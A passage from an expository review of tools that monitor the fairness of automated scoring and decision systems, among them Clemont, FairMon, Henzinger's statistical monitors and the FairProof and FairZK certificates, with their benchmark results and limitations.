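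The limit may be harder to follow because it depends on the similarity metric. If a program learned that metric from thousands of expert judgments, the overseer may not understand why two people count as 0.03 apart. The counterpart doesn't explain the risk score either. Unica can see that the software scores two universities differently, but not why, so she has to investigate.

A positive fairness score remains largely opaque because it depends on all the comparisons that did not produce a violation, and an overseer learns almost nothing about them from seeing one harmless counterpart. A log of every profile the monitor tried would make the search inspectable, but nobody could read thousands of profiles for each applicant.

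### Later implementations

Biewer and colleagues called their demonstration a toy example and planned to build the monitor into a real system. *Taming the AI Monster* presents the same algorithm and university example and adds no experiment. There seems to be no published trial of this monitor on a working scoring system, although a less prominent one may exist. Related work on checking individual decisions includes *Unbiasing on the Fly* (2024), on explanation-guided human oversight, and *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026).

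*FairMon* (Baumeister, Finkbeiner and colleagues, 2026), from another research group in Saarbrücken, presents a publicly available tool that compares groups rather than individuals. The tool reads a stream of decisions, plots two groups' rates over time, and raises an alarm when the gap between them exceeds a chosen limit. The user writes the rule in RTLola, a language for monitoring systems while they run.

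The researchers used FairMon to examine content moderation in the Google Play Store in December 2025. Software handled over 90 percent of the moderation decisions on Italian and English content throughout the month. For German content, the share often fell below 80 percent but came close to 100 percent at weekends. FairMon does not invent counterparts or query the system that makes the decisions, so it couldn't have found Alexa's counterpart.

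An organisation could use both kinds of monitor. In a hiring example from Gaube and colleagues, managers who review individual applicants have access to warnings, while technicians watch a dashboard of fairness measures. Biewer and colleagues also suggest keeping a log of individual fairness scores and checking whether some groups receive negative scores more often. The university would need to know applicants' race for this analysis, but it would not have to give that information to the scoring software or Unica. If the contract produced more false alarms for one group than another, the log could show a difference caused by the monitor rather than the scoring system.

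## Tests of fairness monitors on recorded decisions

A bank that rents its credit-scoring system from another company may not be allowed to submit thousands of invented applicants for every real one, but it has a record of its own decisions. *Clemont*, a tool that Gupta and colleagues presented in 2025, checks individual fairness from this record alone, using the threshold rule in its runtime form. It stores every past decision. When a new one arrives, it lists every earlier person who got a different result and is within a set distance, or *radius*, of the new person. Gupta and colleagues call this list the *witness set* and suggest passing it to human experts.

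Suppose Ana and Ben's bank runs Clemont with a similarity metric that ignores towns. If Ana applied first, Ben's refusal would raise an alarm that listed Ana. If Ben applied first, his refusal would raise no alarm. The alarm would come later, when the bank approved Ana, and it would list Ben. An overseer who looked only at flagged refusals would never reopen Ben's case.

### Searching a growing record

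The simplest way to find neighbours is *brute-force search*, which calculates the distance between the new person and everyone on record. With a million past decisions and 20 features, each new decision requires comparing up to 20 million pairs of values, and the work grows with every applicant.

An index can save much of that work. A *k-d tree*, for example, repeatedly splits the record in two, say into people with incomes above and below €40,000, so that a search can skip any part that lies entirely outside the radius. But many such indexes don't accept new entries, and rebuilding one after every decision would take too long, so Clemont can use *periodic re-indexing*. It keeps recent decisions in a separate buffer, searches the index for older neighbours and checks the buffer by brute force. When the buffer reaches a set size, say 10,000 decisions, Clemont moves them to the main record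 and rebuilds the index.

Gupta and colleagues also designed a search that uses *binary decision diagrams*, compact data structures that engineers use to verify hardware and software. This method cuts the range of each feature into intervals as wide as the radius. If the radius for age is one year, everyone aged 34 falls into the same interval. The diagram records which combinations of intervals have already occurred, and a new person leads to one of three results:

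- Nobody on record has the same combination or an adjacent one. There can't be a neighbour, so the search ends.
- The only matches have exactly the same combination. They must all be within the radius, so Clemont doesn't need to measure any distances.
- Some people have an adjacent combination. They may or may not be within the radius, so Clemont calculates exact distances for the candidates it has found.

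The diagrams work only if the distance between two people is the largest difference in any one feature. Under this measure, two applicants who differ by 0.1 in each of 20 features are as close as two who differ by 0.1 in just one. But two people who differ only in a yes-or-no feature coded as 0 or 1 are 1 apart, so at the radius of 0.16 that Gupta and colleagues used in their fairness tests, Clemont would never compare a man with a woman unless the metric left sex out.

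On three standard fairness datasets, brute force took 0.3 to 0.7 milliseconds per decision on a laptop, and the decision diagrams took 0.7 to 5.4. To test longer records, the researchers used 10.5 million entries from a particle-physics dataset and made up an output for each. Brute force remained reasonably fast, although by the end it was comparing each new entry with more than ten million earlier ones. The decision diagrams were fastest with few features and a large radius, but in a separate test they became the slowest method as the number of features grew. A lender could accept any of these delays, because a loan applicant can wait a few seconds.

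### Violations in three datasets

The fairness tests used the German credit data, the Adult dataset of US census records and the COMPAS data from Broward County. Gupta and colleagues ran each dataset through small neural networks from two earlier projects, one that learned fair representations of people's data and another called CertiFair. Each project supplied an ordinary model and one trained to be individually fair. The table gives the share of people for whom Clemont found at least one earlier neighbour with a different result:

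| Dataset | People | Fair representations: ordinary | Fair representations: fairness-trained | CertiFair: ordinary | CertiFair: fairness-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German credit | 1,000 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 2.9% | 0.0% |
| Adult | 48,800 | 0.1% | 0.0% | 23.2% | 2.5% |
| COMPAS | 6,200 | 1.8% | 0.2% | 55.4% | 40.6% |

Fairness training lowered every rate that was above zero, but sometimes only slightly. CertiFair's fairness-trained model still gave about 2,500 people in the COMPAS data a different result than it gave an earlier neighbour.

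On COMPAS, a model's rate depended more on which project it came from than on whether it had fairness training. The ordinary model from the other project had a rate of only 1.8 percent. Gupta and colleagues don't explain the difference, but the projects may have prepared the data differently, and a radius of 0.16 includes more people if the features have a smaller scale. A low rate also doesn't show that a model is good, because the comparison leaves out accuracy.

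The zeros for the German data are weak evidence of fairness, because a thousand people described by 31 features may have few close neighbours. The first person on any record can't trigger an alarm, because there is no one earlier to compare them with. As the record grows, each new person is more likely to have a close match, so a bank's violation rate could rise for years without any change in its model.

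Small errors in the data can also change who counts as a neighbour. *A Geometric Theory of Robust Fairness Audits* (Maity, 2026) studies audits that compare each person with a fixed number of nearest neighbours. Suppose an audit uses ten, and someone's tenth-nearest neighbour is 0.30 away and the eleventh is 0.34 away. Maity proves that the same ten people will remain the nearest if everyone's features shift by less than a quarter of that gap, or 0.01. Larger shifts can change the audit's verdict even if the model's decisions stay the same. If the audit averages agreement over the ten neighbours, replacing one can move the result by up to 0.1.

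When Maity added small random shifts to real datasets, neighbours changed much more often in the COMPAS data than in Adult or a bank-marketing dataset. Clemont uses a fixed radius instead of a fixed number of neighbours but has a similar weakness. A minor correction to someone's recorded income could move them from a distance of 0.159 to 0.161, which would put them outside the radius and remove them from the list of neighbours.

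### Whether the counterpart must be real

Biewer and colleagues let their query-based monitor invent counterparts because a real person similar enough for the comparison may never apply. This matters more the rarer such people are. Suppose one applicant in 2,000 resembles the counterpart who exposed Alexa's treatment. The chance that at least one appears among 4,096 applicants is then 87 percent. If only one in 20,000 does, the chance falls below 20 percent. People with unusual records are the most likely to have no match, and the model may also have been trained on the fewest examples of people like them.

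If a bank has a reputation for refusing people from one town, they may stop applying. The bank's record can then look clean because Clemont has no refusals from that town to flag.

Gupta and colleagues argue that a model can be acceptable even if it would treat some similar people differently, as long as those people never appear among its actual cases. A check on real decisions counts only the inputs the model receives in practice, and it doesn't require overseers to consider comparisons with people who could not exist.

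This argument is convincing against checks in which both people are invented, because the unfairness then has no victim. It is weaker against the query-based monitor, which always starts from a real applicant. If the software took points from Alexa because of her university, she lost them whether or not someone from the next university in the ranking applied. The invented counterpart's score is evidence of that loss. That score can still mislead if the counterpart is implausible, since the software might give a strange combination of features a high score that no real applicant would receive.

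Real neighbours have other advantages. Clemont compares results that both people received, so a vendor can't distort the comparison by treating test queries differently. The same search could, in principle, check human decisions. Allegheny's managers could look for similar families whom supervisors had treated differently, but they couldn't ask supervisors to decide thousands of invented cases.

The system may change during the period a record covers. If the bank updates its model in June, Clemont may flag a July rejection because the old model approved a similar applicant in May. Each version could treat people consistently, and the overseer would have to find out whether the bank had a good reason for the change.

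Clemont's witness sets also expose real people's files, and the tool needs everyone's data for as long as it might compare them with someone new. The AI Act requires logs to be kept for at least six months. If a bank deleted everything older than that, the tool could find only recent neighbours. A bank with query access could search for real neighbours first and invent counterparts mainly for applicants who had none.

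### Monitors that keep only counts

A monitor of group fairness needs much less data than a monitor of individual fairness. To compare approval rates in Ana's and Ben's towns, it needs only the number of applications and approvals in each, so it can delete an applicant's record after updating the counts. If it keeps only the counts, it can't be used to identify anyone the bank wronged.

Henzinger, Karimi and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring of Static Fairness*, built such monitors and tried them on simulated lending and college admissions. The monitors stored between 15 and 46 values and took 13 to 54 microseconds to update after each event. Each update gives an estimate and a margin of error. For 95 percent confidence, the margin is:

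margin = √(w² × ln 40 / 2n)

Here w is the width of the range in which the true value could lie, and n is the number of usable observations. A gap between two approval rates can range from −1 to 1, so w is 2. With 1,000 applicants from each town, the margin is about 8.6 percentage points. Reducing it to 2 points takes about 18,400 applicants from each town.

This guarantee applies to each moment separately. An overseer who watches a live display sees thousands of moments, and at some of them the true gap may well lie outside the margin. Henzinger and colleagues offer a stricter guarantee that holds throughout the run with 95 percent certainty. Their formula then gives a wider margin, about 19 points after 1,000 applicants per town. A bank that wants to raise an alarm as soon as a gap appears has to accept this wider margin or risk more false alarms.

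The monitors perform far worse when they lack some of the information that affects a decision. In another lending simulation, the monitor received applicants' groups and the bank's decisions but not their credit scores. The margin then depended on how quickly the effect of the simulated system's earlier states faded, for which the researchers had only a very cautious estimate. After about 700 million events, the estimated gap had nearly settled, but the guaranteed range still covered every possible value. Reducing the margin to 10 percentage points would have taken about a trillion events.

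Decisions can also change the groups they affect. In *Runtime Monitoring of Dynamic Fairness Properties*, Henzinger, Karimi and colleagues (2023) consider a bank that gives eligible people from two groups the same chance of a loan. If one group defaults more often, its average credit score falls, and a policy that looked fair widens the gap between the groups' average scores. Their monitor estimates this gap after every loan. The estimate requires knowing how much each repayment or default changes a group's average, for example by one point divided by the size of the group.

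They tested this monitor on simulated lending and on a simulated agency that divided its attention between locations. They suggest that independent watchdogs could use such monitors without knowing how a system works. A watchdog would still depend on the bank for honest data about loans and repayments. Cano Cordoba, Henzinger and Kueffner (2025), in *Algorithmic fairness*, treat the general problem more abstractly, as a sequence of coin tosses whose bias may change over time.

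Baumeister and colleagues tested FairMon, the group monitor from Saarbrücken, on the outputs of real decision systems. They replayed the COMPAS data and used FairMon to compare how often people in each group who reoffended within two years had scored above 6. It raised an alarm whenever the difference between groups exceeded 10 percentage points, which happened repeatedly. ProPublica had counted scores above 4 as predictions of reoffending, so its percentages aren't directly comparable with FairMon's.

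Timing would limit what an overseer could do with such an alarm. FairMon can update this rate only when someone reoffends, so the scores behind an alarm may be up to two years old. One version of the rule also starts each group with 100 imaginary reoffenders, 50 of whom scored high. This keeps the first few cases from causing a false alarm, but makes real differences look smaller at first. After 100 real reoffenders in each group, a true gap of 20 points would appear as 10.

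The COMPAS rule takes 13 lines in FairMon, down from 30 in *Stream-Based Monitoring of Algorithmic Fairness* (2025). This should make mistakes easier to spot, although most caseworkers would struggle to read even 13 lines of a specialised language.

Google Play automated less of its moderation for German content than for Italian or English, except at weekends, according to FairMon's analysis of decisions that large platforms must report to an EU database. Baumeister and colleagues suggest that there may be too few fluent moderators for some languages. Staff working hours could explain the weekend pattern. But the counts don't show which decisions were wrong, so German speakers could have fared better or worse than the others. The paper's appendix repeats the COMPAS rule where the rule for this comparison should be, so readers can't check from the paper exactly how FairMon calculated the shares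 of automated moderation.

Collecting the data can take longer than analysing it. Instagram reported about 5.5 million decisions on one day in November 2025, and the researchers needed nearly two hours to download them all. When they queried the database for only the 380,000 relevant decisions, the download took eight minutes.

### Certificates that keep the model secret

A cryptographic certificate can rule out unequal treatment within a certain distance of one person, covering real and invented counterparts alike, while the bank keeps its model secret. Yadav, Roy Chowdhury and colleagues (2024), in *FairProof*, describe a system that works in three steps:

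1. Before it decides any cases, the bank publishes a *commitment*, a string of characters that ties it to one model without revealing anything about that model.
2. For each applicant, the bank calculates a radius within which everyone would get the same result, whatever their race, sex or other sensitive features.
3. The bank sends the applicant the decision, the radius and a *zero-knowledge proof*, which anyone can check. It proves that the bank calculated the radius correctly from the committed model, but reveals nothing else about the model.

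To find the radius, the bank fixes the sensitive features at one combination of values and measures how far the other features can move before the decision could change. It repeats this for every combination and takes the shortest distance. Two sexes and five ethnic groups, for example, require ten calculations. FairProof uses a simplified calculation that can understate the distance but is easier to prove.

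Before using the shortest distance as the radius, the bank has to check that every combination of sensitive values gives the same decision when the applicant's other features are unchanged. The paper's outline of the algorithm does not list this step. Ana's 648 points are 8 above the cut-off in her own town and 7 below the cut-off in Ben's. If town is a sensitive feature and points are the only other feature, her radius should be zero, because changing her town changes the decision. Without the check, the bank would use the shorter of the two distances and get a radius of 7 points.

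Applicants could also misread a correct certificate. Someone just above a cut-off will have a small radius even if the model is fair, since a slight change in income could reverse the decision. A bank that refused everyone could issue certificates with an unlimited radius, because no change to an application would alter the decision.

On the German credit data, FairProof took an average of 1.17 minutes to produce a certificate without using several processors in parallel. Each certificate was only 43.5 kilobytes. At that speed, a university with 4,096 applicants would need about 80 hours, which is acceptable for an annual admissions round but slow for an online lender. The method also covers only one family of neural networks.

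*FairZK* (2025) proves a bound on a model's fairness from its parameters and summary information about the inputs, without using a particular dataset. It produced a proof for a model with 47 million parameters in 343 seconds. A bank could prepare a proof for each version of its model, but a proof about the whole model would not show how the model had treated Ben.

With FairProof, an applicant no longer has to trust the bank to use the same model for everyone, if the commitment is sound. Yadav and colleagues rely on existing commitment methods and did not implement one. The applicant still has to trust that the bank used the right records and that nobody changed the decision afterwards. FairProof's metric gives sensitive features no weight and all other features equal weight, so a model could use postcode as a substitute for ethnicity and still receive a large radius.

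### Old datasets and missing overseers

Clemont's fairness tests used records of real people, but the models' decisions had no effect on them. The Adult dataset is for predicting whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year, so nobody lost a loan or a job because of a wrong prediction. The COMPAS records date from 2013 and 2014, and Clemont used them to check small networks that researchers had built, not the score that courts used. The 55.4 percent figure is therefore not the share of defendants whom COMPAS treated unfairly.

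Clemont's exact search methods find every violation in the record under the chosen metric and radius. The violation rates therefore measure the models more than the monitor. They also depend on a radius of 0.16 that no lender, court or regulator had approved. Nobody reviewed the flagged pairs to see how many were unfair.

Gupta and colleagues deliberately altered some of their images, so they knew where to expect problems. A lender could similarly change the results of a few hundred applicants in an old log, then ask loan officers to find the changed results with and without the monitor. This would show whether a witness set helps people recognise unfair treatment.

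No overseer took part in any of these tests, so they also leave out the work of dealing with alarms. If a reviewer spent five minutes on each of the roughly 2,500 people whom Clemont flagged under CertiFair's fairness-trained COMPAS model, the reviews would take about 210 hours. Some of those people could have dozens of neighbours on their lists. A smaller radius would reduce the workload but also remove some comparisons that a reviewer might have recognised as unfair.
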